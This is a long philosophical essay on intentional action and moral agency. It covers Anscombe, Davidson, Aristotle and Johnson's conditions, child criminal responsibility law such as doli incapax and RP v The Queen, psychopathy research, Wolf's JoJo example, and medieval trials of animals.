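# Acting intentionally and being a moral agent: humans, animals, companies and AI

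## What it means to act intentionally and to be a moral agent

A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be right or wrong and which others can fairly hold accountable for them. The standard example is an ordinary adult human. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or benefit, and that deserves moral consideration for its own sake. Ordinary adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a moral patient because it cannot do wrong.

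According to a long tradition in philosophy, an entity is a moral agent when it acts intentionally within a society or environment, among others whom its actions can affect. Intentional action is behaviour for a reason, which an observer can explain by what the agent wants and believes. Someone who opens a window to let in air acts intentionally, unlike someone who stumbles and knocks it open. Philosophers developed this criterion with adult humans in mind, and later writers have applied it to animals, companies and computer programs. Whether these qualify depends on details that hardly matter for adult humans, such as whether a reason has to be a mental state and whether acting "among others" requires more than being able to hurt somebody.

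### Intending and aboutness

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property a state has when it is directed at something. This property has no special link with intending to do something. A belief about a bridge or a fear of dogs has it without being a plan to do anything.

In *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) gave an example that shows how an intention differs from a record of what someone does. A man goes round the shops with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man comes home with margarine, the detective's list is wrong. The shopper's list is not wrong, because it expresses what he intended to buy, and his mistake was buying margarine instead.

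Both lists have what philosophers call derived aboutness. Ink on paper is about butter only because people write and read it that way. The shopper's own thought of butter seems to need no reader, which makes its aboutness intrinsic. Deborah Johnson relies on a similar distinction in *Computer systems* (2006). She holds that artefacts have the intentionality their designers put into them but no mental states or "intendings to act", and she therefore denies that computers are moral agents. Even if one rejects her conclusion, showing that a system's states are about the world does not show that it intends anything.

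### Aristotle and Kant

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that people praise and blame voluntary actions but pardon, and sometimes pity, involuntary ones, and he asked what distinguishes the two. Compulsion makes an action involuntary. A person is compelled when the movement originates outside him and he contributes nothing to it, as when wind or captors carry him off. Nobody would throw cargo overboard in fair weather, but a captain who does so in a storm moves his own limbs and could refrain, so Aristotle counted the act as mostly voluntary.

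Ignorance of the particulars, such as what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument or to what end, also makes an action involuntary if the person regrets it afterwards. Aristotle's examples include a man who kills someone with a drink meant to save him, and another who mistakes a sharp spear for one with a button on its point. A voluntary action therefore originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances. Ignorance of what one ought to do does not excuse an action. Aristotle thought people responsible even for the unjust character that produces this ignorance, because they formed that character by acting unjustly, much as athletes develop their abilities through practice.

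Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that choice is narrower than voluntary action, because children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. He defines choice as deliberate desire for things in one's own power. A person who deliberates takes an end for granted and works backwards through the means until reaching something he can do now. A dog trotting to its bowl moves itself, knows where it is going and in some sense has a reason, but it has not deliberated. Agency could therefore require only voluntary action, or it could also require choice, and "acting for a reason" falls awkwardly between the two.

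Scholars disagree about what Aristotle required for moral responsibility. He ties praise and blame to voluntary action, and he says children and animals can act voluntarily, which seems to imply that they are responsible for what they do. Paul Carron largely accepts that conclusion. On his reading, people may aptly praise or blame a child or an animal for what it causes through its own conscious activity at the time, though it lacks the responsibility over time that an adult has. Others reply that Book III explains when it is proper to express praise and blame, and was not meant as a theory of moral responsibility. If Carron is right, Aristotle's account supports counting many more beings as agents than people who appeal to it usually want.

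Johnson takes Kant as the best-known representative of the idea that human beings can reason about how to behave and then choose, whereas everything else behaves from necessity. For Aristotle it was enough that the movement start in the agent. A Kantian also requires it to be free of the necessity that governs stones and, on this picture, animals. Kant did not think anyone could observe whether a choice is free. He located freedom in the "noumenal" self, the self as it is apart from how it appears in experience, and held that people who make a choice cannot help believing that they choose freely. This makes freedom hard to use as a test for unfamiliar entities, since nobody can inspect a noumenal self, even another person's.

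### Anscombe's question and Davidson's cause

Twentieth-century philosophers set freedom aside for a while and asked what an intentional action is. People speak of intending to do something, of doing something intentionally, and of doing one thing with the intention of achieving another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention describes finding what unites these three uses as the main task of the philosophy of intention.

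For Anscombe, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes comes when falling asleep. "For no particular reason" does answer the question, so idle doodling still counts as intentional.

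Anscombe's most discussed case concerns a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump. This refills a house's water supply with contaminated water, which poisons the people inside. He does one thing under several descriptions, and if he means to kill them, each description gives the reason for the one before. Now suppose he knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this reply falls outside the range of answers that defines intentional action, so he does not poison them intentionally. She recognised the worry that this might let a man settle what his intentions are merely by stating them. Most people would still blame this man severely. People can be blamed for things they do knowingly without intending them, so the criterion cannot be that every blameworthy result was intended. At most it can say that a blameworthy agent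 acts intentionally under some description, here pumping.

Anscombe also denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature of it, some inner event standing behind the movement. The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with much of her account and rejected her view of causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, lays out the argument of the essay named in that title. A man flips a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He turned on the light intentionally and did not alert the burglar intentionally, and the difference seems to lie in what he wanted and believed. Davidson called the relevant pair a primary reason. In Speaks's reconstruction, if an agent A does something intentionally, then for some property F:

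1. A has a favourable attitude towards actions that are F;
2. A believes that this action is F;
3. the attitude and the belief cause A to do it.

The causal clause is the controversial part. Davidson defended it by arguing that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A nephew may be fond of his aunt and also hope to inherit from her, and it makes sense to ask which of these reasons led him to visit her. Davidson argued that without causation, the word "because" in "he went because he was fond of her" remains unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action calls the view that such explanations are somehow causal the dominant position.

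Davidson himself found the flaw in this account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He has the want and the belief, and they cause him to let go, yet he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The attitude and belief have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out that way. The deviation can also occur outside the body. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses, but the noise sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death.

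Speaks describes two kinds of reply. The modest one is that a causal theory of perception faces the same gap, and that part of the work of filling it can be left to empirical science. The bolder one is that a simple bodily action is intentional if the agent keeps guiding it while it happens, and that a more complicated action is intentional if events follow the agent's plan. This handles both cases rather well, because nobody was guiding the climber's fingers and the pigs were not part of anyone's plan. A later paper, *On deviant causal chains*, argues that no general criterion is needed. That may be acceptable for humans, because people recognise the ordinary route from wanting to doing when they see it. An investigator would have to examine that route in an entity built quite differently.

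### The five conditions of the standard account

Johnson summarised this tradition in a list of five conditions, which she took from work with Thomas Powers. On the standard account behind the list, moral agency requires outward behaviour caused by the agent's own mental states, which must include an intention to act. For example, Ruth has a neighbour who plays loud music at night. She wants quiet, believes that a switch in the hallway cuts the power to his flat, and decides to use it.

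1. The agent has internal mental states such as desires and beliefs, and one of them is an intending to act. Ruth has her wish, her belief about the switch and her decision.
2. There is an outward, bodily event. Ruth's hand pushes the switch down.
3. The internal states cause the event and direct it at some state of the world. Her wish, belief and decision move her hand, and they aim at a silent flat.
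4. The behaviour has an outward effect. The power goes off.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone whom it can harm or help. The neighbour loses an evening's work.

Suppose instead that a wasp stings Ruth as she stands in the hallway, and her arm jerks and hits the switch. The neighbour loses just as much work. Ruth may even have been wishing for quiet at that moment. But she formed no intention, and the sting moved her arm, so both the mental conditions on the list and their causal role are missing. Johnson says it makes no sense to talk of moral responsibility for behaviour such as reflexes and sneezes. Removing only the causation requires a version of the climber example, in which Ruth makes up her mind and the thought of what she is about to do makes her hand tremble and slip.

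Without the outward event, Ruth has only a resolution that she never carries out. If the switch is dead, there is no effect, and if the neighbour has moved out and left a radio on a timer, there is no patient. By Johnson's list, neither case includes a complete action for moral evaluation, yet people do blame attempts, and courts punish some of them. The last two conditions seem to describe a completed wrong. They tell us less about what kind of entity Ruth is, since she is still a moral agent when the switch she pushes is dead.

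All five of Johnson's conditions can be met even when the result is unforeseeable. For example, the neighbour has a guest that night who depends on an electric breathing machine. Ruth cannot know this, and the guest dies when she cuts the power. Johnson covers such cases with a separate principle that people are not responsible for consequences of their intentional behaviour that they could not foresee. In Anscombe's terms, Ruth's act was intentional under the description "cutting the power" but not under the description "killing the guest". Aristotle would call this ignorance of the particulars and ask whether it came from carelessness, because he thought it right to punish people for ignorance they had the power to avoid.

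The intending in the first condition is contested. Johnson gives the example of John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack, with the same gun at hand, does not. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intending to act, and that this came from his freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious" because it is non-deterministic. One can accept the intending without accepting this account of its origin. Davidson noted a more ordinary possibility, that a person may have every reason to act and simply fail to put the want and the belief together. In P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a character called the optimist makes the more general point that determinism would not imply that nobody ever decides anything or acts intentionally. The standard account therefore has two versions. One requires only an intention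 that causes the action. Johnson's requires an intention that comes from a special kind of freedom, so it rules out from the start anything that behaves from necessity.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

"Moral agents are those who act intentionally" can mean that intentional action is necessary for moral agency, so nothing that is unable to act intentionally is a moral agent. It can also mean that intentional action is sufficient, so anything that acts intentionally, with effects on others, is a moral agent. A single entity that plainly intends things but that nobody could fairly blame would refute sufficiency, but not necessity. Refuting necessity would take an entity that deserves blame although it has no intentions of any kind.

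The claim that moral agency requires the ability to act intentionally is compatible with holding people responsible for negligence. Aristotle reports that penalties were doubled for offences committed when drunk, since the offender had it in his power not to get drunk. Such a person did not intend the harm, but he can act intentionally and could have taken care, which is all the claim requires.

Writers often shift between treating conditions as necessary for moral agency and treating them as sufficient. Johnson mainly treats hers as necessary, since failing one is enough to exclude computers. But she also tells defenders of machine agency that they can either attack her account or accept it and show that computers meet the conditions. Showing this would prove that computers are moral agents only if the conditions were sufficient.

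Whether acting intentionally is enough to make someone responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their ends and what they care about. Someone is accountable for an act when others may fairly blame or punish them for it. Suppose a man's upbringing in a closed sect has sincerely convinced him that outsiders do not count, and he is cruel to a stranger. His cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he cares about, but whether he is accountable depends on whether he could fairly be expected to know better. Acting intentionally meets much of the requirement for attributability. It is much less clear that it is enough for accountability, and holding something accountable is part of treating it as a moral agent.

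### What might have to be added

Normative competence, the ability to grasp moral reasons and guide conduct by them, is the most direct candidate for what moral agency requires. An agent with this ability can see that an action would hurt someone, understand that this counts against it, and hold back for that reason. Aristotle's refusal to excuse people who do not know what they ought to do is compatible with this requirement, because he was speaking of people who could have learned it and who spoiled their own judgement by the way they lived. His reasoning does not apply to an entity that never had the capacity.

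John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at the process that produces the action. On their theory, responsibility requires guidance control. As a first approximation, they say in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), a chapter first printed in 1998, that an agent has guidance control when the action issues from the agent's own "weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". The test holds fixed the process that actually led to the action and changes the reasons. The process is weakly responsive if there is some situation in which it would have led the agent to recognise a good reason to do otherwise and to act on it. Ruth would presumably have left the switch alone if she had seen a notice beside it warning of medical equipment on the circuit. A man with an overpowering compulsion to wash his hands wants to wash, believes that turning the tap will let him, and turns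 it, so he satisfies Davidson's three clauses. But he lacks guidance control if no reason could stop him.

The finished theory requires moderate responsiveness, which includes being regularly receptive to reasons, recognising them in an intelligible pattern and not just once by luck. The mechanism that produces the behaviour must also be the agent's own. Ovenden explains in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* that agents make it their own by coming to see themselves as the agents of that behaviour. Critics have objected that someone could meet all these conditions and still act against a particular reason that he was unable to recognise, in which case it seems wrong to hold him responsible. This objection pushes the theory back towards normative competence, because responsiveness to other reasons is little help if the agent cannot recognise the moral ones.

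Strawson instead began by comparing two people who tread on someone's hand, one by accident while trying to help and the other out of contempt. The pain may be the same, but the resentment differs because people care a great deal about others' attitudes and intentions towards them. Strawson then distinguished two kinds of plea that make resentment subside. Pleas like "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" change how people see the injury, but the person remains a proper target for resentment on other occasions. Pleas like "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted" change how people see the person altogether. They stop taking the participant attitude, which includes resentment and gratitude, and take the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train the person. Strawson's test of the difference is that you may fight with such a person but "you cannot quarrel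 with him".

This explains why acting intentionally seemed to be enough for moral agency. Among normal adults, the most common excuse is "He didn't mean to", which denies intention. But whether someone meant to do something is a separate question from whether he is open to resentment at all. A child may fully intend what he does, and "He's only a child" is still a reason not to resent him.

However, Strawson describes a practice that already has its members. The Open University's *Philosophy* course explains that, for him, the commitment to attitudes such as resentment is part of the general framework of human life and is not open to review in the way that particular cases within it are. This offers some reassurance to anyone worried about determinism, but it is less useful for deciding whether a newcomer belongs inside the framework. People swear at cars that will not start, but this does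 not make the cars moral agents. Something must make resentment appropriate, and the natural suggestion is that it is the target's ability to understand the demand for regard that resentment expresses. On that reading, Strawson's account also requires normative competence, and adds that this competence shows itself in dealings with other people.

### Two readings of "within a society or environment"

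The criterion describes an entity that acts intentionally within a society or environment, and this phrase can be read in two ways. On the causal reading, the entity can affect others, which is what Johnson's fourth and fifth conditions capture. This requirement is very easy to meet, since even a falling branch affects others, so only the word "intentionally" limits which entities qualify.

The other reading gives weight to the word "society" and requires the entity to take part in a practice whose members ask one another for reasons and give them. Anscombe's account is closer to this reading. Frey (2023) describes it as anchored in our practice of asking for and providing reasons that explain and justify what we are up to, and O'Brien calls the approach "strikingly social". But asking about an entity's reasons is different from asking the entity for them. We can explain that a cat is crouching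 because it is after a bird, and Anscombe herself allowed for intention in animals, but no one expects the cat to give that explanation. To take part in the practice, an entity must be able to answer for itself, understand when it is told that its reason was a bad one, and ask the same of others.

Fluent answers would not be enough for that. By Davidson's point about "because", the reason an agent offers must be the one that moved it, and people can give good-sounding reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. With that proviso, the social reading makes it far more plausible that the criterion is sufficient, because someone who can give and criticise reasons in this way already has much of what normative competence and Strawson's participant attitude require. It does so by including those requirements in the word "society", so the test no longer rests on intentional action alone.

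## Young children and psychopaths: intentional action without full responsibility

A four-year-old wants his sister's toy. He waits until their mother leaves the room, hits his sister and takes it. His want and a belief cause him to hit her, and the blow hurts her, so he meets every condition on Johnson's list. His parents will scold him, partly to teach him, but they will not blame him as they would blame an adult who planned the same thing. If acting intentionally in ways that affect others were enough for moral agency, it would be hard to justify blaming him less. For centuries, criminal lawyers have had to decide what such a child lacks and how to prove that an older child has it.

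### The minimum age and the presumption of incapacity

Two rules protect children from conviction. The first is the minimum age of criminal responsibility. Mondaq's *NSW To Review Presumption That Children Cannot Be Guilty Of Criminal Offences* explains that a court cannot convict a child below that age, even if the prosecution could prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. The second is a presumption called *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of evil", which covers children who have reached the minimum age but are under 14. The prosecution can overturn this presumption with evidence about the particular child.

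Under the old common law, children under seven could not be convicted. The British Parliament raised that age to eight in 1933 and to ten in 1963, as the House of Lords (2009) recounted in *R v JTB*. The presumption continued to protect children between that age and 14 until Parliament abolished it for England and Wales in section 34 of the *Crime and Disorder Act 1998*. The wording left it arguable that only the presumption had gone, and that a child could still escape conviction by showing that he had not known he was doing wrong. The Law Lords rejected this argument and held that Parliament had abolished the whole defence for children aged ten or over, according to New Law Journal's *R v JTB* (2009). English courts therefore no longer consider separately whether a ten-year-old understood that the act was wrong, though courts in parts of Australia still do.

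### What the prosecution had to prove in RP v The Queen

The leading Australian case is *RP v The Queen* (2016), in which the High Court acquitted a boy of two sexual offences against his younger brother. RP was about eleven and a half at the time and his brother was six. Nobody disputed what had happened. RP had used force, covered his brother's mouth, stopped when an adult came home, and told his brother to say nothing. Justice Gageler accepted that RP knew his brother was unwilling and in distress, and that he expected punishment if anyone found out. RP acted intentionally by any test that Anscombe or Davidson proposed.

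The prosecution also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that RP knew his conduct was seriously wrong. The court explained that this means morally wrong, whether or not the child knows the law, and that knowing an act is "merely naughty or mischievous" is not enough. Gageler said the child must know the act is seriously wrong "by normal adult standards", so the child's own ethics do not settle the matter. A court may not infer this knowledge just because the child did the act, however obviously wrong it was. The prosecution needs other evidence, which might come from how the child carried out the act, a police interview, his progress at school or his life at home.

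Almost none of this evidence existed for RP. Two reports, written when he was 17 and 18, put his intelligence in the borderline range, and a psychologist thought someone might have molested him. The prosecution offered no school records from the time and did not call his father. The trial judge had relied on the force, the distress and the secrecy. The High Court answered that even very young children hide sexual play because they know it is naughty, and that nobody can assume a child of this age understands that hurting a younger sibling is seriously wrong.

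The judges did not find that RP lacked this understanding, and Gageler called the matter "a real and unanswered question". So the case is not a proven example of someone who intends harm but cannot see that it is wrong. It does show judges treating intention and moral understanding as separate facts that each need proof. The court's summary of the presumption blurs this distinction a little by describing young children as lacking the capacity for *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that most crimes require. Gageler was more exact when he wrote that the prosecution must prove more than the elements of the offence.

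The judgment also describes moral understanding as patchy. A child with possessions of his own will grasp what is wrong with theft sooner than what is wrong with forgery or fare evasion. Some ten-year-olds understand that their acts are seriously wrong, and some children of nearly 14 do not. The court quoted the English jurist Glanville Williams, who pointed out an awkward result in 1954: the more warped a child's moral standards are, the safer he is from conviction. The court replied only that the policy was not self-evidently outmoded. Williams's complaint also applies to any theory that excuses adults who cannot see what is wrong with what they do.

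After the decision, convictions of young children in New South Wales fell sharply. The state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR, examined the change in *Did a High Court decision on doli incapax shift court outcomes?* (2025). In the seven years to 2023, the proportion of defendants aged 10 to 13 with a guilty outcome fell from 76 per cent to 16 per cent, and guilty pleas fell from 54 per cent of cases to 14 per cent, Shepparton News reported, while police charged roughly as many children as before. Children were no less able to understand wrongdoing, but prosecutors now had to prove that understanding, which courts had often been willing to assume.

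No similar fall occurred in Queensland, Western Australia or Tasmania, where statutes define the test. Bar News' *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (2023) explains that Queensland's test is whether the child had the capacity to know that the act was wrong. A child who could have seen that an act was wrong, but never considered it, might be guilty under that test and innocent under the one in *RP*. Queensland's test is closer to normative competence, which is an ability, and Aristotle's refusal to excuse avoidable ignorance also supports a test of capacity. An official review in New South Wales nevertheless rejected a "capacity to know" test, partly because it would be inconsistent with the rest of criminal law, according to Dairy News Australia's *Law experts want high bar for convicting kids to stand*.

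On 27 November 2025, the state's parliament passed a law that writes the presumption into statute and gives courts rules for deciding from the surrounding circumstances whether a child knew the conduct was seriously wrong (LSJ, 2025). The government said its changes would make the presumption easier to rebut, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Advocates warn more children will be ‘churned through the system’*. The law seems to restore some weight to the kind of evidence that failed in *RP*.

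### Where legislatures put the minimum age

Legislatures set widely different minimum ages of criminal responsibility and keep changing them. In the United Kingdom the age is ten everywhere except Scotland, which raised it from eight to 12 in 2021 under a 2019 law. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly were due to debate an increase to 14 in June 2026, according to Offaly Independent's *‘Reckless’ to consider raising age of criminal responsibility* (2026). Minnesota raised its age of delinquency from ten to 13 on 1 August 2026, a change that a state legislator attacked in EIN Presswire's *Rep. Ben Davis* (2026). In Australia, the Northern Territory lowered its age from 12 to ten in 2024, while the Australian Capital Territory raised its age to 14 in 2025, with exceptions for some grave offences.

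England and Wales considered changing the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten, in 2026 and decided against it. In May the Ministry of Justice promised in *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026) to consider whether ten still fits the modern understanding of childhood. In June the Bar Council, which represents barristers, recommended 14. It relied on research into how children's brains develop, as Legal Cheek's *Bar Council calls for age of criminal responsibility to be raised* (2026) reported, and on evidence that prosecution makes further offending more likely. In the year to March 2025, courts found 1,590 children aged ten to 14 guilty and sent 22 of them straight into custody.

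In November the justice minister, Jake Richards, ruled out the change. He told LBC, in *Kids who committed crimes like robbery or ABH won’t have to disclose*, that some quite young children commit "pretty horrific offences" and that the public expects the courts to step in. He was arguing from protection and public confidence, and did not claim that ten-year-olds understand what they are doing. Many of the Bar Council's points would hold even if ten-year-olds did understand. The minimum age is therefore weak evidence of when a child becomes a moral agent.

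In the most famous English case, two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger in 1993, and a Crown Court tried and convicted them when they were 11. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the trial was unfair because the boys could not participate effectively in it, as The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* recounts. A child may know that an act is gravely wrong when he does it and still be unable to follow the charge or answer it. That inability matters if moral agency requires taking part in a practice of giving reasons.

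### Can psychopaths tell moral rules from conventions?

If psychopaths have an excuse, it may last for life, whereas children usually outgrow theirs. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, shallow emotion, manipulation and persistent antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a trained rater scores 20 items using an interview and the person's records, for a maximum of 40 points. People with high scores can form and carry out elaborate plans. Criminal courts generally hold them responsible, and the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962) excludes from its insanity defence any abnormality shown only by repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

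Philosophers who would at least partly excuse psychopaths usually say that psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons. For evidence, they have relied on a task from developmental psychology that contrasts moral rules, such as not hitting another child, with conventional rules, such as not talking in class. Most people say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Judith Smetana, in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), found that nursery-age children already make this kind of distinction.

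James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in high-security hospitals in England, and reported the results in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). He told them short stories about children who broke one kind of rule or the other, then asked whether the act was all right, how bad it was, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if the teacher had said beforehand that anyone could do it. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

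The psychopaths in Blair's study treated conventions as if they were moral rules, saying that even talking in class would be wrong with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected the reverse, that they would treat moral rules as conventions that a teacher could lift. He suggested that these men wanted to show they had learned the rules because they hoped for release. This is plausible, but it weakens the result, since a man who calls everything very wrong to impress an interviewer may still know which acts are worse. With ten people in each group, the study could not separate this explanation from a real failure to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

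Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed their experiment to remove this incentive. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), they tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners in advance that half of the listed acts were morally wrong, meaning wrong even without any rule against them, and asked them to classify each act. Someone who labelled every act morally wrong would misclassify half of them, so exaggerating no longer helped. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners did, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

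That conclusion is suitably modest, because telling people how many acts belong in each group may turn the task into a test of whether they know how others classify acts, which anyone who has grown up among ordinary people has had years to learn. But in a later review of many studies, *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?*, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) found only small associations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, which also counts against a gross deficit.

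The moral/conventional task also has critics. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction*, asked people about harmful acts outside the schoolroom, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Many participants thought the whipping was acceptable three hundred years ago, when it was common practice on ships, but not today. So ordinary adults sometimes judge by custom whether a harm is wrong. Passing the classroom version of the task also cannot be sufficient for the understanding that courts looked for in RP, since nursery-age children pass it.

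The experiments don't rule out that psychopaths know which acts are wrong but are unmoved by that knowledge. If so, most of them would satisfy the test in *RP*, which depends only on what the defendant knew. They might still lack normative competence, which includes the ability to guide conduct by moral reasons as well as recognise them. Similarly, a tone-deaf person can learn from others which notes are out of tune but still be unable to correct his own singing by ear.

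### Susan Wolf's JoJo

The American philosopher Susan Wolf made the best-known argument that moral responsibility requires normative competence in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). She imagined JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and adopts his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he reflects on the kind of person he is, he wholeheartedly approves.

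Wolf used the example against theories that hold people responsible for actions that come from their deeper selves, meaning the values they endorse when they reflect. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson had defended versions of this idea. It explains why a kleptomaniac who hates his urge to steal may have an excuse, but it doesn't excuse JoJo, because his cruelty expresses what he values. Wolf still doubted that JoJo was responsible, because she doubted that anyone with his upbringing could have turned out otherwise.

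Wolf argued that JoJo is not excused merely because he did not create his deeper self, since nobody does. A person would already need some values in order to choose others, so if responsibility required people to create themselves, nobody would be responsible for anything. The difference, she argued, is that ordinary people can see that some of their values are mistaken and change them. JoJo cannot, because his upbringing damaged the judgement he would need to notice the mistake. Wolf called this missing ability sanity, and based her definition on the M'Naghten rules, the English test for legal insanity, under which courts ask whether defendants knew what they were doing and knew that it was wrong. The High Court of Australia drew on the same rules when it explained what a child must know.

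Wolf extended the point, with more hesitation, to slave owners in the 1850s and to Germans who grew up under the Nazis, whose societies encouraged their mistaken values. But a bad upbringing makes moral insight harder, not necessarily impossible, and JoJo hears his victims beg. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, David Faraci and David Shoemaker (2010) presented versions of the story to ordinary people. Participants thought JoJo somewhat less blameworthy than a man without such a childhood, but still blamed him a good deal. Their judgments fit a partial excuse better than a complete one. They do not settle whether JoJo is to blame, but they undercut any claim that the story makes his innocence obvious.

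### Whether contempt is enough for blame

T. M. Scanlon denies that blame requires this competence. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that a person who cannot see the force of moral reasons is still open to criticism. If someone kills because he places no value on other people's lives, that is a fault in how he governs himself, and the criticism is directed at that fault. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) treats blame as a change in one's relationship with a person, such as withdrawing trust or goodwill, in response to attitudes that have damaged it. Blame in this sense does not require that the other person could have done better.

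Matthew Talbert developed the position for psychopaths in *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008) and *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest* (2012). He argues that victims resent the attitude an action expresses. A psychopath can weigh reasons. He knows that his victim is in pain and does not want to be, and he judges that this is no reason to stop. In judging this way, he treats the victim as someone who does not count. His judgement has this meaning for the victim whether or not he could have judged differently, so resentment is fitting. Talbert also sees blame as a protest, which a victim can have reason to make even if the wrongdoer will never understand it.

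In *The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited* (2007), Neil Levy doubts that a psychopath can show contempt in the relevant sense, arguing that someone with no grasp of moral reasons cannot express the kind of ill will that deserves blame. A walker who steps on a beetle shows no disrespect for beetles if he has no idea that they could have any claim on him. Talbert can answer that the psychopath differs from the walker because he understands that people have plans, feel pain and object to what he does. Gary Watson raises another objection in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), which develops Strawson's view by describing resentment as a demand addressed to the wrongdoer. It makes little sense to blame someone who cannot understand that demand.

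The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of responsibility. Scanlon and Talbert have a strong case that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him and that his victims have reason to hate it. Wolf and Watson have the stronger case about accountability, particularly where it includes punishment, because it seems unfair to make someone suffer for missing a reason he could not see. Wolf's view would still allow a state to lock JoJo up to protect the people he would otherwise torture.

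Children are a problem for Talbert's view. RP knew that his brother was distressed and carried on, which looks like a judgement that the distress did not matter. If that is enough for blame, the court's further question about his moral understanding was irrelevant. Talbert could reply that a child's judgements about reasons are too unsettled to express a real stance towards other people. But he would then be accepting that intending to hurt someone, and knowing that they are in pain, does not always amount to contempt, and that it matters how developed the agent's judgement is.

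For Wolf, therefore, an agent that intends harm without understanding why it is wrong shows that intentional action is not sufficient for responsibility. The agent acts for reasons, and others may restrain it, but they cannot fairly hold it to account. Talbert thinks the same agent may be blameworthy, provided it understands that others have interests and judges that those interests don't matter. But he also requires more than intention for blame. Ruth, for example, intended to cut the power, but she showed no contempt for a guest whose breathing machine she didn't know about.

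## Animals: from medieval trials to experiments on helping and punishment

In January 1386 the hangman of Falaise, in Normandy, was paid ten sous and ten deniers for executing a sow that had torn the face and arms of a child, who died. His receipt also lists ten sous for a new glove. The American scholar Evans (1906), in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*, reports that the court sentenced the sow to be mutilated in the head and forelegs and then hanged, and that she was executed in the public square wearing a man's clothes. A fresco in a local church showed the execution until about 1820, when the whole building was whitewashed.

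If the people of Falaise believed that the sow had murdered the child, they thought that she meant to kill the child and was responsible for doing so. English law today does not hold children under ten criminally responsible.

### Whether the courts attributed intent

Some of the records that Evans collected do suggest that judges thought about the animals' minds. In 1379, three sows near Saint-Marcel-le-Jeussey killed a swineherd's son. The court condemned the sows, and also two whole herds as accomplices, because the other pigs had rushed up with cries that seemed to show approval. The Duke of Burgundy pardoned the herds after a prior, who did not want to lose his pigs, petitioned him. In 1567, a court at Senlis hanged a sow for the "cruelty and ferocity" with which she had killed a baby. In 1750, a court condemned a man for bestiality with a she-ass at Vanvres but acquitted the animal,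 on the ground that he had forced her. The local prior and leading villagers had signed a certificate of her good character. The plea that she was forced is the same kind as Strawson's "He was pushed", and it makes sense only if she could have been guilty in other circumstances.

Other cases are weaker evidence than they seem. At Savigny in 1457, a court hanged a sow for killing a five-year-old but spared her six bloodstained piglets. Girgen (2003), in *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals*, says this was partly because of their youth and their mother's bad example, which would make the reasoning similar to *doli incapax* for children. Evans says it was because nobody could prove the piglets had taken part. Girgen notes that scholars disagree about whether medieval jurists generally thought animals capable of criminal intent. In his 1283 work on the customs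 of Beauvaisis, the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir objected to trying animals because they do not know good from evil.

Holding a trial does not settle the matter either. Ancient Athens had a procedure for trying stones and other objects that had killed someone. French judges sometimes put animals on the rack, but Evans doubts that they expected a confession. He thinks they only wanted to follow every step the law prescribed.

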